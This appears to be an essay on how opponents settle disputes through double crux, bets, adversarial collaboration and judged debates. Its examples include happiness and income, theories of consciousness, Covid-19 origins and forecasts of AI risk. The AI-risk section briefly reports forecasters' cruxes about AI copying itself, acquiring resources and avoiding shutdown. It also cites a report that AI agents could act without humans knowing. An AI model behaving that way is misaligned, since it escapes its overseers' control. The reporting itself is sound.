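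Researchers could try to operationalise "wrong" itself. If it meant "causes more suffering than pleasure", they could in principle estimate the answer, but they would have assumed the utilitarian view before collecting any data. If it meant "most people disapprove", a survey would settle the matter, but a vegetarian who thought the majority was mistaken would be contradicting herself. Either definition would give the two sides a number they could agree on, but it would not answer the question either side was asking.

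Measurement can change some people's minds about eating fish. If experiments somehow established that trout feel nothing, a utilitarian who objects to eating trout only because they suffer would have to drop the objection. The result wouldn't affect someone who avoids fish because trawling depletes fish stocks, since her argument doesn't depend on what trout feel.

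## Tests that both sides accept in advance

Opponents who agree on a measure beforehand can also agree on what each possible result will mean. They might look for a claim that would change both their minds, make a bet, or design a study together.

### Double crux

A crux is a subsidiary claim that would change a person's mind on the main question if it proved false. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that teaches reasoning skills, developed a method for finding a crux that two opponents share, which it calls double crux. Suppose Anna wants a town's schools to stop buying trout from a local farm, and Ben wants them to continue. The method takes them through these steps:

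1. They state the disagreement precisely. Here it is whether the schools should buy from this farm next year, not whether fish farming is good.
2. Each looks for their own cruxes. Anna objects because she believes that the farm's trout take minutes to lose consciousness out of water. Ben supports the purchase because he believes that the farm stuns them within seconds.
3. They look for a claim that is a crux for both of them and on which they disagree, such as "most of the trout are unconscious within ten seconds".
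4. Each imagines having been wrong about this claim and checks that they really would change their mind. If Ben realises that he would still want the cheap fish, he has to look for another crux.
5. They investigate the claim or, if they can't settle it directly, treat it as a new disagreement and begin again.

Anna and Ben have turned an argument about what schools ought to do into a question that a vet could help answer. They could do so only because both think prolonged suffering is a reason not to buy the fish. If Ben thought the suffering of fish didn't matter, the farm's methods wouldn't be a crux for him. People who trust different kinds of evidence have a similar problem, because their search for cruxes may lead back to the question of what counts as evidence, and they share no way to settle that.

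Dan, a CFAR staff member, listed disagreements that he expected the method to suit, such as whether to revive an online forum or build a new one. The people in his examples mostly want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. CFAR compared the method to a folk recipe in its first public explanation, and Sabien calls his account in *Double Crux* "preliminary/tentative". The method is best read as practical advice from people who have taught it.

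### Bets

People who bet on a claim lose money if they are wrong. If Anna thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely and Ben thinks it is 30 per cent likely, she can pay him 55 cents for a promise of a dollar if the claim turns out to be true. Each expects to gain 25 cents on average. They can't both be right, so each has a reason to reconsider before accepting the bet.

The bet also needs a rule for settling it. "Unemployment will rise" is too vague. A better bet is that the statistical office's first published rate for next December will be higher than its first published rate for this December. Offices often revise their figures later, so the bet should say which version counts. The bettors should also name somebody to decide unclear cases.

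In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts. The two could have disagreed about what counted as "clear", so it helped that Koch was willing to concede. The bet established that researchers had not found a signature by the deadline, but left open whether one exists. Koch offered to make the same bet for another 25 years.

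### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who disagree can also run a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman originated this method, which he called adversarial collaboration. In its strictest form, each side first describes the other's position to the other's satisfaction. They then agree on the data and measures, and each side writes down what it predicts and what it will conclude if the prediction fails. They register these commitments publicly before anyone collects data. A neutral party mediates or runs the experiment, and everyone publishes the result together, whatever it is.

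Kahneman took part in such a test himself. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no such plateau. In over a million reports from people about how they felt at that moment, happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. The rise was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

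Kahneman and Killingsworth set out to explain the contradiction, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. They considered a hypothesis that neither had tested before, that feelings vary with income differently in a happy majority and an unhappy minority, and reanalysed Killingsworth's data. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that the plateau exists, but only among the least happy 20 per cent. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in this group rose with income up to $100,000 and then stopped. It kept rising steadily among people in the middle of the happiness range, and rose faster above $100,000 among the happiest.

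These patterns can average out to a straight line. Suppose that, above $100,000, each doubling of income adds nothing to the happiness of the least happy fifth of people, one point to the middle three fifths and two points to the happiest fifth. The average gain is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1 point. If the average gain per doubling is also one point below $100,000, the averages will show no change in the rate of increase at $100,000.

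The 2010 study found a plateau because it asked people yes-or-no questions about how they had felt the day before. A contented person and a delighted one would both say they had felt happy, so the answers could not show any further improvement. Killingsworth and colleagues acknowledge that Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness and mislabelled it as happiness, and that both earlier studies had failed to anticipate that the spread of happiness changes with income.

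Both men therefore changed their minds, but the circumstances were favourable. Each had found a real pattern, and the joint answer explained both, so neither had to disown his data. They could also check the answer in a data set that one of them already had. This test was less strict than predicting new data, since people can always find some pattern in results they already hold. The data compare richer people with poorer ones, so they do not show that a pay rise would make a given person happier. Deaton did not take part, and according to a note in the paper, readers should not assume that he endorses its conclusions.

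### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium followed the strict form more closely in testing two theories of how the brain produces experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex.

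*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, reports an experiment in which supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither agreed beforehand on the design, the conflicting predictions and how to interpret each outcome. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible pictures for between half a second and one and a half seconds, while recording brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors outside the head that detect magnetic fields and, in some patients, electrodes that surgeons had already placed inside the skull. The table sets out the main predictions.

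| Prediction | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the brain carries information about the picture | Workspace | Partly confirmed, with some features of the picture missing |
| The front of the brain and early visual areas synchronise | Workspace | Confirmed |
| A new burst of activity occurs when the picture disappears | Workspace | Mostly absent |
| Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture does | Integrated information | Confirmed |
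| Areas at the back stay synchronised while the picture lasts | Integrated information | Not found |

Neither theory came through intact. The press release, idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), described the results as challenging core assumptions of both.

The quarrel had grown worse before the paper appeared. The consortium announced its first results in June 2023, and that September 124 academics signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central claims, and they objected to news coverage that presented the theory as well tested. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate between the theories' proponents as at times acrimonious. The signatories had not joined the agreement about what the predictions would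 show, so it did not bind them. Dehaene and Tononi had joined it and co-wrote the paper that reports the failed predictions, but neither gave up his theory.

### The Rootclaim debate

Some questions about the past may never be settled by a decisive observation, so opponents need judges. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which publishes probability calculations on disputed questions. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Where no later event would reveal the answer, he would debate before judges whom both sides accepted. Rootclaim had concluded that Covid-19 probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer who thought the virus had passed to people from animals at a market in the city, accepted the bet in the comments of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

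Agreeing on terms is often the hardest part. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had once failed to arrange a bet with Wilf about vitamin D, and a similar bet between Wilf and an opponent of vaccines had been stuck for a year on the choice of judges. Wilf and Miller quickly agreed on two judges, an entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. They watched three long sessions in which both sides presented their cases and then answered questions from the judges and each other. Each judge would give a separate verdict and could declare a draw.

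Miller's main evidence was the market. The first confirmed patient sold goods there, and half of the first 40 patients had a connection to it. Only about one in 10,000 of the city's residents worked there, so he put the chance that an escaped virus would first appear there at one in 10,000. Wilf answered that doctors had found patients from the market because they were looking there, and that an infected person could have carried the virus in from elsewhere. The main evidence for Wilf's side was a short stretch of the virus's genetic code that helps it infect human airways. None of the roughly 1,500 related viruses has one, and scientists at the Wuhan laboratory had taken part in a proposal to add such stretches to viruses they collected.

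Both judges decided for Miller in 2024. He had estimated beforehand that each judge was 80 per cent likely to favour him, which would make his chance of losing both 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors were independent. The errors were not independent, because both judges heard the same arguments from the same two sides, so the risk was somewhere between 4 and 20 per cent.

The debate shifted the views of people who watched it. Alexander went from about 50 per cent confidence in an animal origin to 90 per cent. On a prediction market about which side would win, Wilf's side began with a 70 per cent chance, and Miller's chance rose as the organisers released the videos. Some of the later movement probably came from hints in the participants' behaviour, and traders were predicting the judges' decision, not the origin of the virus. Miller's skill as a debater may also have swayed viewers. Wilf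 conceded in his closing argument that Miller knew far more about the subject than his own side did.

Wilf accepted that he had lost the bet but did not change his mind, and Rootclaim's next analysis gave a laboratory escape an even higher probability. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blames how the judges combined the numbers. He had deliberately avoided extreme figures, to allow for errors in his own reasoning, and he thought Miller had not. For example, if the market evidence favours an animal origin by 10,000 to 1 and the genetic evidence favours the laboratory by 20 to 1, together they favour an animal origin by 500 to 1. Wilf said he could have put the genetic evidence at a million to one. With the same market evidence, the laboratory would then have been ahead by 100 to 1.

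This complaint is partly right. Very large odds should allow for the chance that the argument behind them is mistaken, and evidence of 10,000 to 1 on both sides of a question suggests that somebody has miscalculated. But the judges said their calculations only supplemented their reading of the evidence. One wrote 30,000 words about that evidence and doubted that calculation was an appropriate method. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* adds that Miller had not meant his most extreme odds seriously.

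The two men had agreed on who would decide, but not on how much any piece of evidence should count, so Wilf could pay up and still reject the reasoning. Afterwards he said that everything depended on whether the cluster of patients at the market was extremely strong evidence or negligible. It would have been useful to agree before the debate that this was the central question.

### Worried and unworried forecasters

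*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find the cruxes of their disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction and a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were worried, and most of these worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts.

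The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing on a private forum and talking one to one, often with a moderator. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the worried participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously, a change that happened outside the project.

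Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives some of the median answers that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
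|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the worried side agree on a theoretical way to keep AI's goals in line with people's | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

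The evaluators' finding was among the best shared cruxes because it would make the median sceptic ten times as worried. But sceptics thought it very unlikely, and without it the worried side's estimate would fall only to about 23 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted both outcomes by their probability and calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

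Some of this was unavoidable. Under standard Bayesian reasoning, people cannot expect their beliefs to shift in a predictable direction, so someone at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of moving to 1 per cent. The two sides also wanted different evidence. A theoretical solution would reassure the worried almost completely but would not change the sceptics' views. For each side, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

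The two sides might also interpret the same result differently. "Avoid shutdown" could describe a program that restarts copies of itself on rented computers, or one that breaks into secure systems to survive there. Somebody who expects AI to be dangerous will probably imagine the break-in, while a sceptic will probably imagine the program that merely restarts copies of itself. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, whose evaluations the question named, says that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation without humans knowing. This is related to the crux, which also requires that the agents could acquire resources and successfully resist being turned off.

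The sceptics came from a tournament that the institute held in 2022, and some of the shorter-term forecasts made there can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions. Participants badly underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent.

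This does not clearly count against the sceptics, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups also expected more progress in green technology than occurred. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the scores are little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

A bad score need not change a sceptic's mind about the risk. On one crux, whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic had put the risk at about 0.12 per cent if it did and 0.10 per cent if it did not. Sceptics had been wrong about how quickly AI would improve, but most of them already expected it to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They mainly doubted that AI would want to kill everyone and that it could do so by 2100.

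### Why defenders move less than onlookers

The income case is the only one in which participants gave up a position because of the joint test. Koch admitted he had lost his bet, and Wilf accepted that the judges had ruled against him, but neither changed his underlying belief. Most of the change in opinion in the Covid-19 debate was among spectators.

Defenders of a theory may be proud or have careers invested in it, but even without such motives they would change their minds less than onlookers. As Cronbach and Meehl noted about psychological tests, a prediction can fail because of the experiment and not the theory. Dehaene's supporters, for instance, can suggest that viewers stopped attending to a picture before it disappeared, and so were never conscious of its disappearance.

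Suppose a defender is 90 per cent sure of a theory, while an onlooker thinks it 50 per cent likely. Both are 70 per cent sure that the experiment can detect the predicted effect, whether or not the theory is true. If the theory is true and the experiment works, the effect will appear. Otherwise, it will appear half of the time. If it fails to appear, the defender's confidence in the theory should fall from 90 to 73 per cent, and the onlooker's from 50 to 23. The defender will mostly blame the experiment, and her confidence in it will fall from 70 to 19 per cent. She has made no mistake, given her starting beliefs, but someone watching her explain the failure away might well think she had.

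Opponents can limit this by checking that the experiment can detect the effect before they use it to test the theory. If the defender had been 98 per cent sure that it could, the effect's absence would have lowered her confidence in the theory from 90 per cent to 15. Physicists made this check when they calibrated their gravitational-wave detectors. Calibration is much harder for a theory of consciousness, because researchers have no known case to calibrate their measurements against.

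Reinterpreting an unfavourable result is sometimes correct. When Killingsworth's data contradicted the 2010 plateau, the joint analysis showed that the earlier questions were at fault. That reinterpretation could have been refuted, because it predicted that the plateau would appear only among unhappy people. Dehaene's supporters could test theirs in a similar way by predicting a burst of activity when viewers have to watch for the moment a picture disappears, and then running the experiment.

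### Later evidence and newcomers

A common reply is that the original opponents don't need to change their minds, because later evidence and new people will decide the dispute. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. The reply fits the ulcer story quite well, since microbiologists, who were less attached to the acid theory, took up the search for the bacteria while many stomach specialists scoffed.

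It fits the cases here less well. In the income dispute, Killingsworth was the newcomer and his million reports were the new evidence, but Kahneman himself changed his mind. In consciousness research, newcomers have mostly added theories. PsyPost mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 biological theories and a broader 2024 count that found more than 200. The consortium published its paper only in 2025, so it is too early to tell whether younger researchers will abandon either of the theories it tested.

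In 2024 Alexander and Miller each bet a large sum that two years of new evidence on Covid-19 would not lead superforecasters, who leaned towards an animal origin, to favour a laboratory escape. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, the latest poll, in 2026, found superforecasters favouring an animal origin at about the same rate as before, and Alexander won $250,000. He admits that he was betting at least as much on human nature as on the virus. He thought that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds for anything less. The bet had a clear rule, but it measured opinion, so Alexander would have won even if strong new evidence had appeared and the forecasters had not changed their minds.

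Newcomers did matter in that dispute, in the sense that undecided viewers changed their views a lot after 15 hours of argument. They did so because Miller and Wilf had organised the existing evidence for them, although nobody had discovered anything new.

In the AI dispute, later evidence has moved people somewhat. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel forecast the impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, so the group that had expected less moved further. Still, 74 per cent of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast. The experts also underestimated progress on a coding benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think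 About the Future of AI Research* reports that an AI model had already matched the score the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030.

These forecasts concern how much AI will matter, and someone can expect it to matter enormously without expecting it to kill everyone. The panel is also a different group from the 22 people in the 2023 project. Most of the cruxes from that project resolve in 2030, when we can check whether its participants change their estimates by as much as they said they would.
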